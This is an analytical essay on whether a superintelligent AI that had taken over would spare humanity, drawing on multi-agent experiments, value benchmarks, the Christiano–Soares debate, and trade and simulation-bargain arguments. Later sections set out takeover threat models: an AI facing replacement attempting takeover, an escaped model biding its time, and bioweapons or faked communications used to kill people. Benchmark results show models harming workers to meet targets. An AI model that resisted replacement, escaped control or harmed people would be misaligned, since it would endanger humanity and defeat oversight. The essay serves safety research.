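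The teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, in which agents built a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so better models don't always make worse teams.

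To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Team members did these things less often. Many worked only on the module the manager had given them, which is reasonable for one programmer but leaves nobody checking the whole program. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. Controlling for the three behaviors reduced the difference to about 4 points, so they account for 84 percent of it. This is a statistical association, since nobody assigned the behaviors at random, and in the news task it was consistent for only one model.

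The most effective remedy resembles what worked for the orange-bellied parrot, a recovery team with knowledge and authority. It made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis task this brought teams back to about the single agent's level, but it fell short for one model in the news task. A similar arrangement also helped in a third set of tests, in which teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unsavory clients. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions were about safety, and a group chat helped only some models.

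Software tasks provide only limited evidence about whether an AI would preserve humanity. The agents all came from one company's family of models. They were cooperative, had short assignments from people and gained nothing for themselves. The safe choice in the sepsis task was at least 45 percent over the cost target, so the experiment does not show how teams behave when safety costs almost nothing. AIs that could run a solar system could surely appoint a guardian for humanity if they thought of it, and people dying in large numbers would be harder to miss than an error in someone else's module.

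The failure to look at the whole might still matter, because damage from industry builds up in the same way. If a thousand AIs each ran a thousandth of an industry using 4,300 times today's energy, each would warm the Earth by less than a tenth of a degree, but together they would warm it by 42 degrees. Each AI could prefer living humans to dead ones and still find that its own share of the heat made almost no difference. Preventing this would take an agreed limit and somebody with the power to enforce it, and each AI would have to accept slower expansion.

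## Would an AI have even a small motive to keep humans alive?

Nobody has seen how an AI treats people once it no longer depends on them, so in 2023 Christiano and Soares argued from humans, the only powerful minds anyone has observed. Both assumed that developers had failed to give the AI the goals they intended, but they disagreed about whether it might still care a little about people.

### A sample of one

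Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean the share of its resources an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Liking to look at cows doesn't count, since well-made cow-shaped objects might satisfy that taste better. He put humanity's share at more than a millionth. A millionth would be $100 million a year, based on his earlier figure of $100 for a trillionth. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he thought people would spend far more than a trillionth even to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

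By the late 2000s the world was spending about 200 times that $100 million each year on major conservation programs. Some of that money serves tourism, fisheries or a love of scenery, so not all of it is kindness in Christiano's sense, but his estimate leaves plenty of room for error.

He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think there was about a 90 percent chance that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He found it odd to be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know.

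One of his reasons was that minds are messy. Suppose a mind has *n* separate preferences of equal weight, and each has a probability *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an AI has a million separate preferences, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind to humans, the chance that at least one is kind is 63 percent. That one preference would control a millionth of the AI's resources. But if each preference has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the overall chance falls to one in a million. It also falls if the preferences all come from the same source, because then they are not separate draws. So having many messy preferences helps only if kindness isn't extremely rare, and Soares and Yudkowsky think it is.

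Christiano also argued that selection hardly acts on such small amounts of kindness. An animal that gives away a millionth of its food leaves almost as many descendants as one that gives away nothing, and an AI in training would lose about as little. But selection that weak could not produce the kindness either, so it has to arise as a by-product of something else.

Human kindness is only one case, so it is weak evidence about AIs, especially when the people generalizing from it share the trait. Christiano replied that this objection would be fair if someone predicted that AIs would like art because humans do. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether it will be kind, so people aren't asking about kindness just because humans have it. He thought the opposing arguments could lower the chance that an AI would be slightly kind to 50 percent or somewhat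 less, but not close to zero.

Others objected that humans devote far more to eating animals than to protecting them. Christiano had anticipated this, writing that people kill cows to get something they want quite a lot and would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

### Help that nobody would want

Soares granted that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to give existing people what they want, in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would find the right way. It might grant everyone wishes, which would leave only the most careful people alive and well. It would have to decide what a baby wants, and whether that includes growing up. People's preferences are also inconsistent, so they might agree to each change in a series and end up as something they would have refused to become at the start.

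He did not think humans met Christiano's standard either. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. As with the shopper's apples, someone may really want to help fish as they are and still choose a similar project that costs the same.

Christiano expected decent helpers to change course when the people they were helping objected. He added that respect for people's autonomy would be enough to keep an AI from killing them, even without a theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. He seems right about killing, because the wish to stay alive is among the easiest human preferences to detect, and an AI that gave any weight to what people want would probably notice it. His answer is less reassuring about subtler changes, to which people might not object until it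 was too late. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

### Where human kindness came from

In a separate essay, Soares argued that human kindness has contingent causes. Evolution favored it because kind people found allies more easily and so left more children. But an AI might attract allies without kindness, through a reputation for honesty or by letting others inspect its mind. Empathy may also be contingent, arising because people happen to model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI may have nothing like pain, or may model people in a completely different way from how it models itself.

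Yudkowsky had made a similar case with about ten causes, including the trading of favors, closely related neighbors and religion. But Christiano argued that such a long list makes humans less likely to be an extreme case. If ten independent influences each push a species toward or away from kindness, their average varies only about a third as much as a single influence. Yudkowsky also had not shown that each influence was unusually favorable to kindness in humans.

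This reply works well for aliens that evolved in groups, but it is weaker for AIs, because their training may lack most of the ten influences entirely. Christiano answered that training has its own influences, since AIs learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and being kind to humans is an excellent strategy for them.

Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever. If selection had stayed as strong after they became clever, it might eventually have produced people who were kind only when it benefited them. Developers do keep training AIs after they become clever, but Christiano thought this would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training. Being kind to users is no disadvantage for a chatbot, but an AI that learns to win market share or meet deadlines may often score better by disregarding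 somebody.

### AIs that learn from human writing

Much of that exchange concerned minds in general, including those of aliens, but the AIs that companies are building are a small subset of possible minds. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which enables it to imitate characters with about the same range of kindness as those in books and on the internet. These include both Gandhi and Hitler, so imitation alone doesn't determine how an AI would use power. Developers then reward the model for answers that people or other models judge helpful and harmless, which pushes it toward the kinder end of that range.

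The first stage also gives models a detailed knowledge of what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, researchers showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. An AI is therefore unlikely to ruin people's lives simply because it misunderstands them. This doesn't address Soares's concern, because he expected a superintelligence to be able to work out what was good for people but to lack a reason to aim at it.

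Whether an AI that understands human values would also have a motive to keep humans alive depends on how its training goes wrong. It might learn a distorted version of what its developers wanted, such as pleasing people or following the letter of its instructions, which would probably still include some regard for people. Or it might acquire a goal unrelated to anything the developers intended, and behave well in training only to get through it. In the second case, human writing would shape what the AI knows and how it talks, but not its goals. People who expect the first kind of failure tend to agree with Christiano, and those who expect the second tend to agree with Soares and Yudkowsky. Someone unsure which to expect should think a small motive is much more likely in an AI trained the way companies train AIs than in an arbitrary mind.

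An AI could still lose the motive later, either through further training for success at other tasks or through reflection. Soares imagines an AI that is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to distant people it can't see. Once it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to everyone or discard it, and the outcome could depend on a small difference in how it settles such conflicts. Another participant suspected that a reflective mind would give no special weight to the beings that happen to exist, and would prefer to be kind to more appealing ones it could create.

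Humans improved their ideas of kindness over many generations, partly because people who were helped clumsily could complain and resist. An AI that had taken over would be corrected in this way only if it wanted to be.

AIs will also build other AIs. If many of them compete for resources, those that care slightly less about people may grow slightly faster, until almost none care. Christiano's point about weak selection applies here too. If kindness slowed an AI's growth by a trillionth in each generation, the kinder line would be only a billionth behind after a thousand generations. But that calculation assumes kindness always takes few resources, and keeping people alive would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the start.

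### Asking models to choose between lives

The best-known measurements of what models value come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The list ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. The largest models were very consistent. They preferred one state to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples.

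To compare human lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved, *N*, and fitted a curve for each group of people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *U* is the value the model places on the outcome, and *a* and *b* differ from group to group. The numbers at which two groups' curves are equal give an exchange rate between them. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

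The shape of the curve may matter more to humanity's survival than these exchange rates. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds the same value. If the curve held for very large numbers, raising the number of survivors from one to 10,000 would be worth 40 percent as much as raising it from one to eight billion. An AI with such values could get much of what it wanted by saving the population of a small town. But Mazeika and colleagues did not test numbers anywhere near that large.

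The exchange rates depend heavily on the wording. A reader who reran the code suspected that models were choosing which piece of news they would rather receive. People recover from illnesses every day, so a gift of money is bigger news than one more recovery. In one version of the question, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had a 68 percent chance of choosing $30 for itself over a stranger's recovery from a terminal illness. When the question stated that the stranger would die if the model took the money, it chose the stranger's life more than 99.9 percent of the time. The same kind of change reduced the number of American lives GPT-4o would trade for one Japanese life from 6.2 to 1.7, and the number of Christian lives it would trade for one atheist life from 5.9 to 1.4.

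Mazeika replied that he could not reproduce the $30 answer and that the models he tested ranked saving lives above nearly all sums of money. He accepted that models have no single set of values that holds in every context. When he let the models reason before answering, the exchange rates came much closer to one.

The evidence of selfishness is doubtful too. The same reader found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life most when they went to "you", less when the question explained that "you" meant an AI assistant, and least when they went to an AI assistant described in the third person. The model may have answered as if "you" meant a human.

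In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, two at a time, on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries unequally again. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models sometimes express indifference by always answering A, or always B, and they averaged over both orders to cancel this out. The argument from low cost depends on a faint preference. Forcing a choice can reveal one that a neutral option would hide, but it can also create the appearance of a preference where there is none.

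In late 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models. Only Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes about equally, and Arctotherium believed its developer had done this on purpose. If so, a company can choose to change these values. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies the method to later models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which prominent people, companies and countries they favor, not whose lives they would save.

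Most of these comparisons weigh some human lives against others. For humanity's survival, it matters more that the models ranked saving almost anyone above money for themselves. That suggests they have at least some preference for human survival.

Even if an AI had a very faint preference for keeping humans alive, that preference might not last. Mazeika and colleagues had models evaluate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences in particular. An AI with that pattern would protect its main goals, but a very faint preference would be among those it minded losing least.

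### When lives compete with a task

A model can also state a preference and not act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences, including preferences about saving people of different nationalities and religions and animals of different species. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a certain number of lives. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

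Across 8,400 pairs, entries written for an outcome the model had ranked high beat entries written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. Promising a preferred outcome also produced no better work than promising nothing. The models were capable of better work, since entries won 76.8 percent of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well.

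The promised outcome did make a difference when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no promised outcome, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So the models behaved more like agents with a rule against contributing to harm than like agents that wanted to save lives. The poorer work may also be a side effect of training models to refuse harmful requests, with no aim behind it.

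The result for saving lives is only weak evidence against a small motive. The 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 53.6 percent, and a preference strong enough to make an AI give up a billionth of its resources would be far too weak to noticeably improve an essay.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested a more direct conflict. Each of its 2,440 scenarios puts a model in charge of something, such as a farm, and gives it a target and two options. In most scenarios, one option meets the target but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries among the workers, while the other harms nobody but misses the target. In the remaining 1,012, the option that meets the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A sensible manager would accept that damage, so these scenarios help to distinguish concern for people from a habit of avoiding anything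 that sounds harmful.

| Model | Spared people (%) | Spared objects (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 3 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 15 | 41 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87 | 56 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 87 | 9 |

The figures for objects may include a few answers in which the model refused to choose. The last column is a rough measure of concern for people in particular. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always spared people, but it protected furniture nearly as often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished most sharply between people and furniture, yet they harmed people in about half of the scenarios. This was not because they failed to recognize the harm, since the models' judgments of what was harmful matched people's when Simhi and colleagues asked directly. Adding a sentence about the goal's importance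 made some models much more willing to cause harm.

Some models were more willing than others to compromise their concern for people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 responded much the same way whether the harmful option improved performance by 10 percent or 50 percent, as one would expect if they were following a rule. The size of the improvement did affect the other models, which seemed to be weighing the harm against the gain.

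Even the smaller of those gains, 10 percent, is 100 million times a billionth. A model that injures workers for that gain might still give up a billionth to keep them alive, so a poor score on *ManagerBench* doesn't rule out a small motive. A better test of Christiano's view would gradually reduce the gain toward zero and check whether models that harm people for a large gain stop when it is trivial.

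*ConflictBench* (2026) has an AI act out a conflict over many steps, and in some endings the AI survives while people die. In one example, the AI has to stop a runaway vehicle with unstable cargo. It takes risks to protect people, and an assessment of its reasoning found that it planned to sacrifice itself if necessary. But the AI had nothing real to lose, and models are trained on many stories in which the hero does this.

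Developers can read the output of the models in all these tests and retrain them, but nobody could retrain a superintelligence that had taken over. Today's models have learned that kind answers earn approval, so a model that cares about people and a model that has only learned what earns approval would give much the same answers. The two would behave differently once nobody could reward or retrain them, but researchers cannot give a model that much power to find out which kind it is. They can only describe the situation to it, and a capable model may recognize the description as a test.

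## Could trade or fear of being judged give an AI a reason to spare humans?

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive to get something it wanted, just as some of the ranchers who saved the American bison only hoped to sell them. Because keeping people alive would take so few resources, even a very small or very unlikely reward could be enough. Suppose leaving the Earth intact takes 10⁻⁹ of the AI's resources, which is Greenblatt's upper estimate. The AI would then break even if it saw a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth more resources by sparing people.

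### Hotdogs, buns and horses

Trade is the most ordinary incentive an AI might have to spare humans. The law of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo, seems to imply that humans would always have something worth selling, even to an AI that was better at everything. Yudkowsky, of MIRI, illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

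| Country | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time it takes each country to make a hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. So Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, which saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

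The law compares trading with not trading, with Sylvania's workers present in both cases. It leaves out what Freedonia could do with Sylvania's land if the workers were gone. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26, so a selfish Freedonia would take the land if that saved it two. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Americas, where the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land.

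His other example is the horse. Horses could still do useful work after trucks arrived, but the work left for them was often worth less than the hay they ate. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The number of horses has since recovered somewhat, mainly because people enjoy riding them.

To keep the Earth intact by trading with an AI, people would have to produce things that the AI valued more than anything it could do with the sunlight that falls on the planet. That sunlight comes to about 22 megawatts per person, roughly the electricity use of 18,000 American homes. In shelters with indoor farms, each person would need only about 10 kilowatts. People might produce enough to trade for that for a while after a takeover, when the AI was still short of machines, but probably not for long.

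### A greedy AI that thinks about next year

The AI in Thompson's economic model does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It buys the zinc as long as governments can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it. Cases where nobody can punish the AI are harder.

Suppose that a single AI rules and people cannot escape. If it takes everything at once, it gets *S* this year but only *s* in each later year, because people have lost the means or the will to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* every year, which is less than *S* but more than *s*. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with one now. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

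δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future. The same inequality applies when several AIs each control a territory, because people who lose everything to one AI flee to another that takes less, and the first AI loses their future output.

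Even an AI with only one chance to steal from people might get more by paying them. People could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance. It could not steal zinc, for example, that nobody had mined. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. An AI too impatient to wait for delivery would ignore people.

All of this depends on the AI wanting what people make. Thompson defends that assumption with comparative advantage, suggesting that an AI might save its computing power for interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to humans. But the model gives the AI no way to replace people and puts no price on the land and energy they use. Let *r* be what the AI could get each year from that land and energy if the people were gone. Taxing them is then at least as good as replacing them only if

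*T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*r*

With the same numbers and a δ of 0.95, people stop being worth their upkeep when *r* passes 15.8. A more patient AI would keep them at somewhat higher values of *r*, but no AI would keep them once *r* passed 20, the amount it collects in tax. Patience therefore protects people only while the AI gains more from them than it could from using their resources another way. Competition has the same limit, because a rival AI gains nothing by taking in refugees who produce less than their space is worth.

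People are no safer if the AI ignores them, because their ability to keep feeding themselves is only an assumption of the model. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might do enormous harm as a by-product of its work, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would certainly want to, but an AI that needed nothing from them would have no use for the payment.

People also could not rely on a bargain they had made earlier, while the AI still needed them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to their book, that people could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep it. They are probably right that people could not punish it. The remaining proposals rely on someone other than humans to reward or punish the AI.

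### Would aliens care?

A superintelligence that spread through space might meet other civilizations. In an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that aliens might trust an AI more if it had treated its makers well, and that even a small chance of meeting them would justify the few resources needed to spare humanity. Chakrabarti also argues that an AI spread over many stars could not fully control the agents it created, because nothing travels faster than light. By sparing its own makers, the AI might help establish a norm that protected it from those agents.

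Aliens would have to find out how the AI had treated humans, and the AI could easily fake good treatment. Chakrabarti suggests aliens might already be watching, or might have picked up radio signals from Earth, and so could tell survivors from people the AI had recreated later. But those signals have traveled only about a hundred light-years. More distant aliens would learn about humanity mainly from the AI, which could show them forged records or a few thousand contented people.

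If sparing its makers takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, doing so is also weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy, because a ruthless AI that wanted to look trustworthy would spare them too. Aliens might learn more from an AI that had killed its makers, since it would have skipped a precaution that took very few resources. The prospect of being penalized for killing could therefore give an AI a reason to spare humans, but only if enough civilizations expected an AI's makers to survive. Two superintelligences that could inspect each other's code would hardly need to judge each other by how they had treated their makers.

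Aliens might instead object to large-scale engineering of planets and stars, a possibility mentioned in the letter. To satisfy them, an AI would have to give up most of its expansion, which is far more than a billionth of its resources.

### Ten planets for one

An AI could not deceive a judge who was running its whole world as a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns this old idea into a specific offer. If humanity someday builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and humans settle much of the universe, they could run many simulations of civilizations on the verge of building AI. These simulations could be convincing enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over.

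If an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it has to prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people otherwise unharmed and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it tries to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, and one that fails gets at most a computer to run on. An AI that took over the real Earth could not be sure it was not in such a test. Even if it later became confident that its world was real, the change to its code would remain.

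Let *p* be the probability, in the AI's view, that it is in a test of this kind. Let *b* be the reward for passing, and let *c* be what the AI gives up by sparing people if its world is real. An AI that values every galaxy equally should spare them if

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

The table shows roughly how large the reward must be, as a share of everything the AI could reach in a real universe.

| Chance of a test | Reward needed if sparing people takes 10⁻⁹ | Reward needed if it takes 1 percent |
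|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | More than everything |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻³ | More than everything |
| 1 in a billion | Practically everything | More than everything |

If the AI has to give up only 10⁻⁹ of its resources, the offer can work even if the AI thinks a test is very unlikely. But the delay could lose the AI as many as ten galaxies, and ten planets would not be nearly enough to make up for that. Matolcsi anticipated this problem. He estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources, even if aliens were expanding toward it, and thought that humanity could easily offer a ten-millionth of its own future resources in compensation. With those figures, the AI would accept if it thought the chance of a test was above 1 in 11.

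Matolcsi proposes a different offer for an AI that mainly wants to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. It would have a 50 percent chance if it only spared people, and at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. Such an AI might give back far more than the Earth, since it would have little use for the rest of the universe.

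### Bargains between worlds that never meet

Matolcsi regards his plan as a form of acausal trade, a bargain between agents that can never communicate or affect each other. Suppose that humans succeed in one world and an AI that wants only paperclips wins in another. The humans in the first world make some paperclips only if they predict that the AI would spare the humans in its world. The AI spares them because it predicts that the decision to make paperclips depends on this. The bargain doesn't require trust, but each side has to predict the other well.

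In an earlier essay, Soares had argued that skill at such reasoning would not make an AI generous. It would keep its side of a bargain only if doing so furthered its goals, so the other side's choice would have to depend on the AI's. People who build an AI without being able to foresee what it will do have not made their choice depend on its behavior, and it gains nothing by rewarding them. Soares also pointed out that people could not get half the universe by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi accepted much of this but thought these objections did not apply to his own plan. Under that plan, humans would ask for a little and offer more in return, and what they offered would come from worlds in which humans succeeded and have a superintelligence to check what the AI does.

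A commenter objected that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that killing people was safe, and could run far more of them than humans could. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to offer a larger reward than the humans did. He agreed that the number of simulations should not matter to an ideal reasoner, which would care only about how often humans succeed and how large a reward they give. In the inequality, *p* is then the share of worlds in which humans succeed and honor the bargain.

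Soares thought that this share might be tiny. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, whenever a quantum event could go either way, both outcomes happen, in separate branches of the world. Someone may give humanity a 20 percent chance only because they don't know which way things will go, and nearly all the branches that start from today may end the same way. If the failed branches were 75 even-odds quantum events away from success, they would outweigh the successful ones by a factor of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². That is more than the number of stars within reach, so the survivors could not secure a single star for the losers even by trading away everything they had. Once delay is counted, the limit falls to about 30 such events if keeping Earth intact takes 10⁻⁹ of the available resources, and about 40 if keeping humans as uploads takes 10⁻¹².

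In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt used Soares's career to argue that the odds could not be as bad as 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose a takeover would be at least one ten-billionth more likely if Soares had never been born. His birth depended on about one quantum accident, so a few such accidents can change humanity's chances by vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. This is a good argument against the extreme figure, but odds of one in ten billion would still be too low. The survivors would have to hand over ten times everything they owned, and Greenblatt granted that such odds would be rough for trade. Soares replied that he had not meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate, but as the point at which the survivors could no longer trade for a star. He thought that 75 quantum accidents would very likely have been enough to save humanity 50 years ago, but probably not today.

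Matolcsi saw no reason to count only the branches that split off recently, since a human civilization that split off 200 years ago could also offer an AI something in return for sparing humans, if some of its members wanted to. Soares objected that the more distant the rescuers were, the more failed civilizations they would have to rescue. Matolcsi answered that there would also be more successful civilizations to help with the rescues, so only the ratio of successful to failed ones mattered. That seems right, but nobody knows the ratio.

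### Who would pay, and for what?

The survivors would also have to want to give up the resources. Soares suspected that they would rather spend them on good lives in their own world. Matolcsi has promised to give some of his own share and expects others to do the same. Another commenter compared this to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honor a childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The commenter disagreed because future people who valued every galaxy equally would miss that fraction more than a rich adult today would.

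The plan still depends on a small motive, but in the humans who succeed rather than the AI. A motive in humans is easier to believe in because many people alive today would give up a great deal to save their families, though the survivors' families would already be safe.

Other buyers might offer the AI a better deal. Soares imagined a staple-making AI in another failed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip AI turned its last planet into staples. If that last planet were the Earth, the humans would have to beat the offer. He also thought aliens were more likely to buy stored copies of people's brains than anyone was to pay for a human reserve. An AI that expected such buyers could scan everyone's brains and keep the files after killing them.

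Matolcsi tries to prevent this by offering the AI ten planets for leaving living people alone and only two for keeping uploads. But by Greenblatt's figures, keeping uploads takes a thousandth of the resources needed to keep Earth intact. A reward barely large enough to make keeping Earth intact worthwhile would therefore lead the AI to choose uploads. The full reward would have to be about a quarter larger than that minimum for the AI to prefer living people.

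An AI might also suspect that its judge would reward ruthlessness. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* speculates that some AIs that aim to do well by whatever process rewards or selects them might help with a takeover because they expect the winning AIs to reward them afterwards. If an AI thinks that judges who reward ruthlessness and judges who reward mercy are equally likely and would give equal rewards, the two incentives cancel out. Matolcsi thinks the most likely simulators are descendants of the Earth, and that those friendly to humans would have at least as much reason to run such a test as hostile AIs would. If he is right, and sparing humans takes only 10⁻⁹ of the AI's resources, a slightly stronger incentive for mercy could be enough to make sparing them worthwhile.

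The AI would also have to take the simulation argument seriously. Matolcsi admits that it might refuse to give up a planet it can see for a reward from simulators it has never met. He doubts that such an AI could take over, but notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never act on an argument about simulations.

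## What could kill people even if the AI would pay a small price?

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare people, whether because it cares about them or hopes for a reward, will spare them only while doing so takes less than that. The low estimates of what sparing people would take apply to an AI that has already won, has no rivals and can safely wait. Before it reaches that position, sparing people could put everything it wants at risk.

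### Killing to win

Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of taking over by Δ*p*, and the AI values everything it could win at *R*. Sparing people then gives up about Δ*p* × *R* in expected value, so a motive to spare them worth a billionth of *R* is too weak if Δ*p* exceeds one in a billion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt calls a motive large if the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to spare people. A motive at that threshold would still be too weak if killing people raised the AI's chance of taking over by more than 0.1 percentage points.

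How much an AI would gain by killing people depends on how strong it is. Christiano thought killing people would hardly matter to a very powerful AI but might be the easiest way for a weak one to win. A weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would be in danger from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. A lethal virus would remove all three dangers, once the AI had enough robots to manage without people.

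Greenblatt answered that mass killing can also lower an AI's chances of winning, because it provokes a stronger response. His example was AI 2027, a scenario of how AI development might go. In one of its endings, quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an AI builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months. When they get too much in its way, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. Greenblatt argued that by then the killing made almost no difference to whether the AI would win, and that killing people earlier would only have added risk for the AI. If so, the people in this scenario die because of industrial expansion, and even a small motive to preserve them might have saved them.

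Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doubts that the weapons would work so well, because people would also have powerful new technology by then. Their technology would make a plague less effective, but people who can defend themselves are also more of a threat to an AI that hasn't finished taking over.

Greenblatt also found hope in the fact that coups usually kill a very small part of a country's population. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, found that just under half of 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 involved any deaths. Commenters objected that coup leaders avoid bloodshed because they want a population to rule, which an AI would not need. Greenblatt replied that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few citizens. Another commenter answered that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that other countries impose sanctions after massacres.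 An AI that meant to take over the whole world would not need to keep foreign customers.

De Bruin's other findings suggest when a takeover might be bloodless. Coups against military rulers were less violent than coups against civilian dictators. Military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed, and they tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to stay in power. People would likewise have most reason to surrender to an AI if they could see that they had lost and expected to live. But an AI could promise to spare them whether or not it intended to.

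An AI might also use existing weapons to take over. One commenter feared that an AI with just enough working robots to rebuild would start a nuclear war by faking human communications. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He thought mass deaths were more likely if there were many rogue AIs, since only one of them would have to benefit from killing. A comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey from December 2025, adds that developers usually shut models down fairly soon. A model facing replacement might therefore attempt a takeover despite a low chance of success, and that attempt would probably require violence or the threat of it. A model that had escaped could wait until it was strong enough to take over without either.

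### A month's lead over a rival

Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If all the AIs paused for a month to keep people alive, together they would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything they could ever reach, but an AI that paused alone would lose far more.

Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and they eventually divide the universe in proportion to the size of those industries. If only one pauses for a month, it ends up with 48.6 percent of the universe instead of 50 percent. It loses 2.9 percent of its share, which is 1.7 billion times the fraction it would have lost if both had paused. In a war, an AI that fell a month behind could lose everything.

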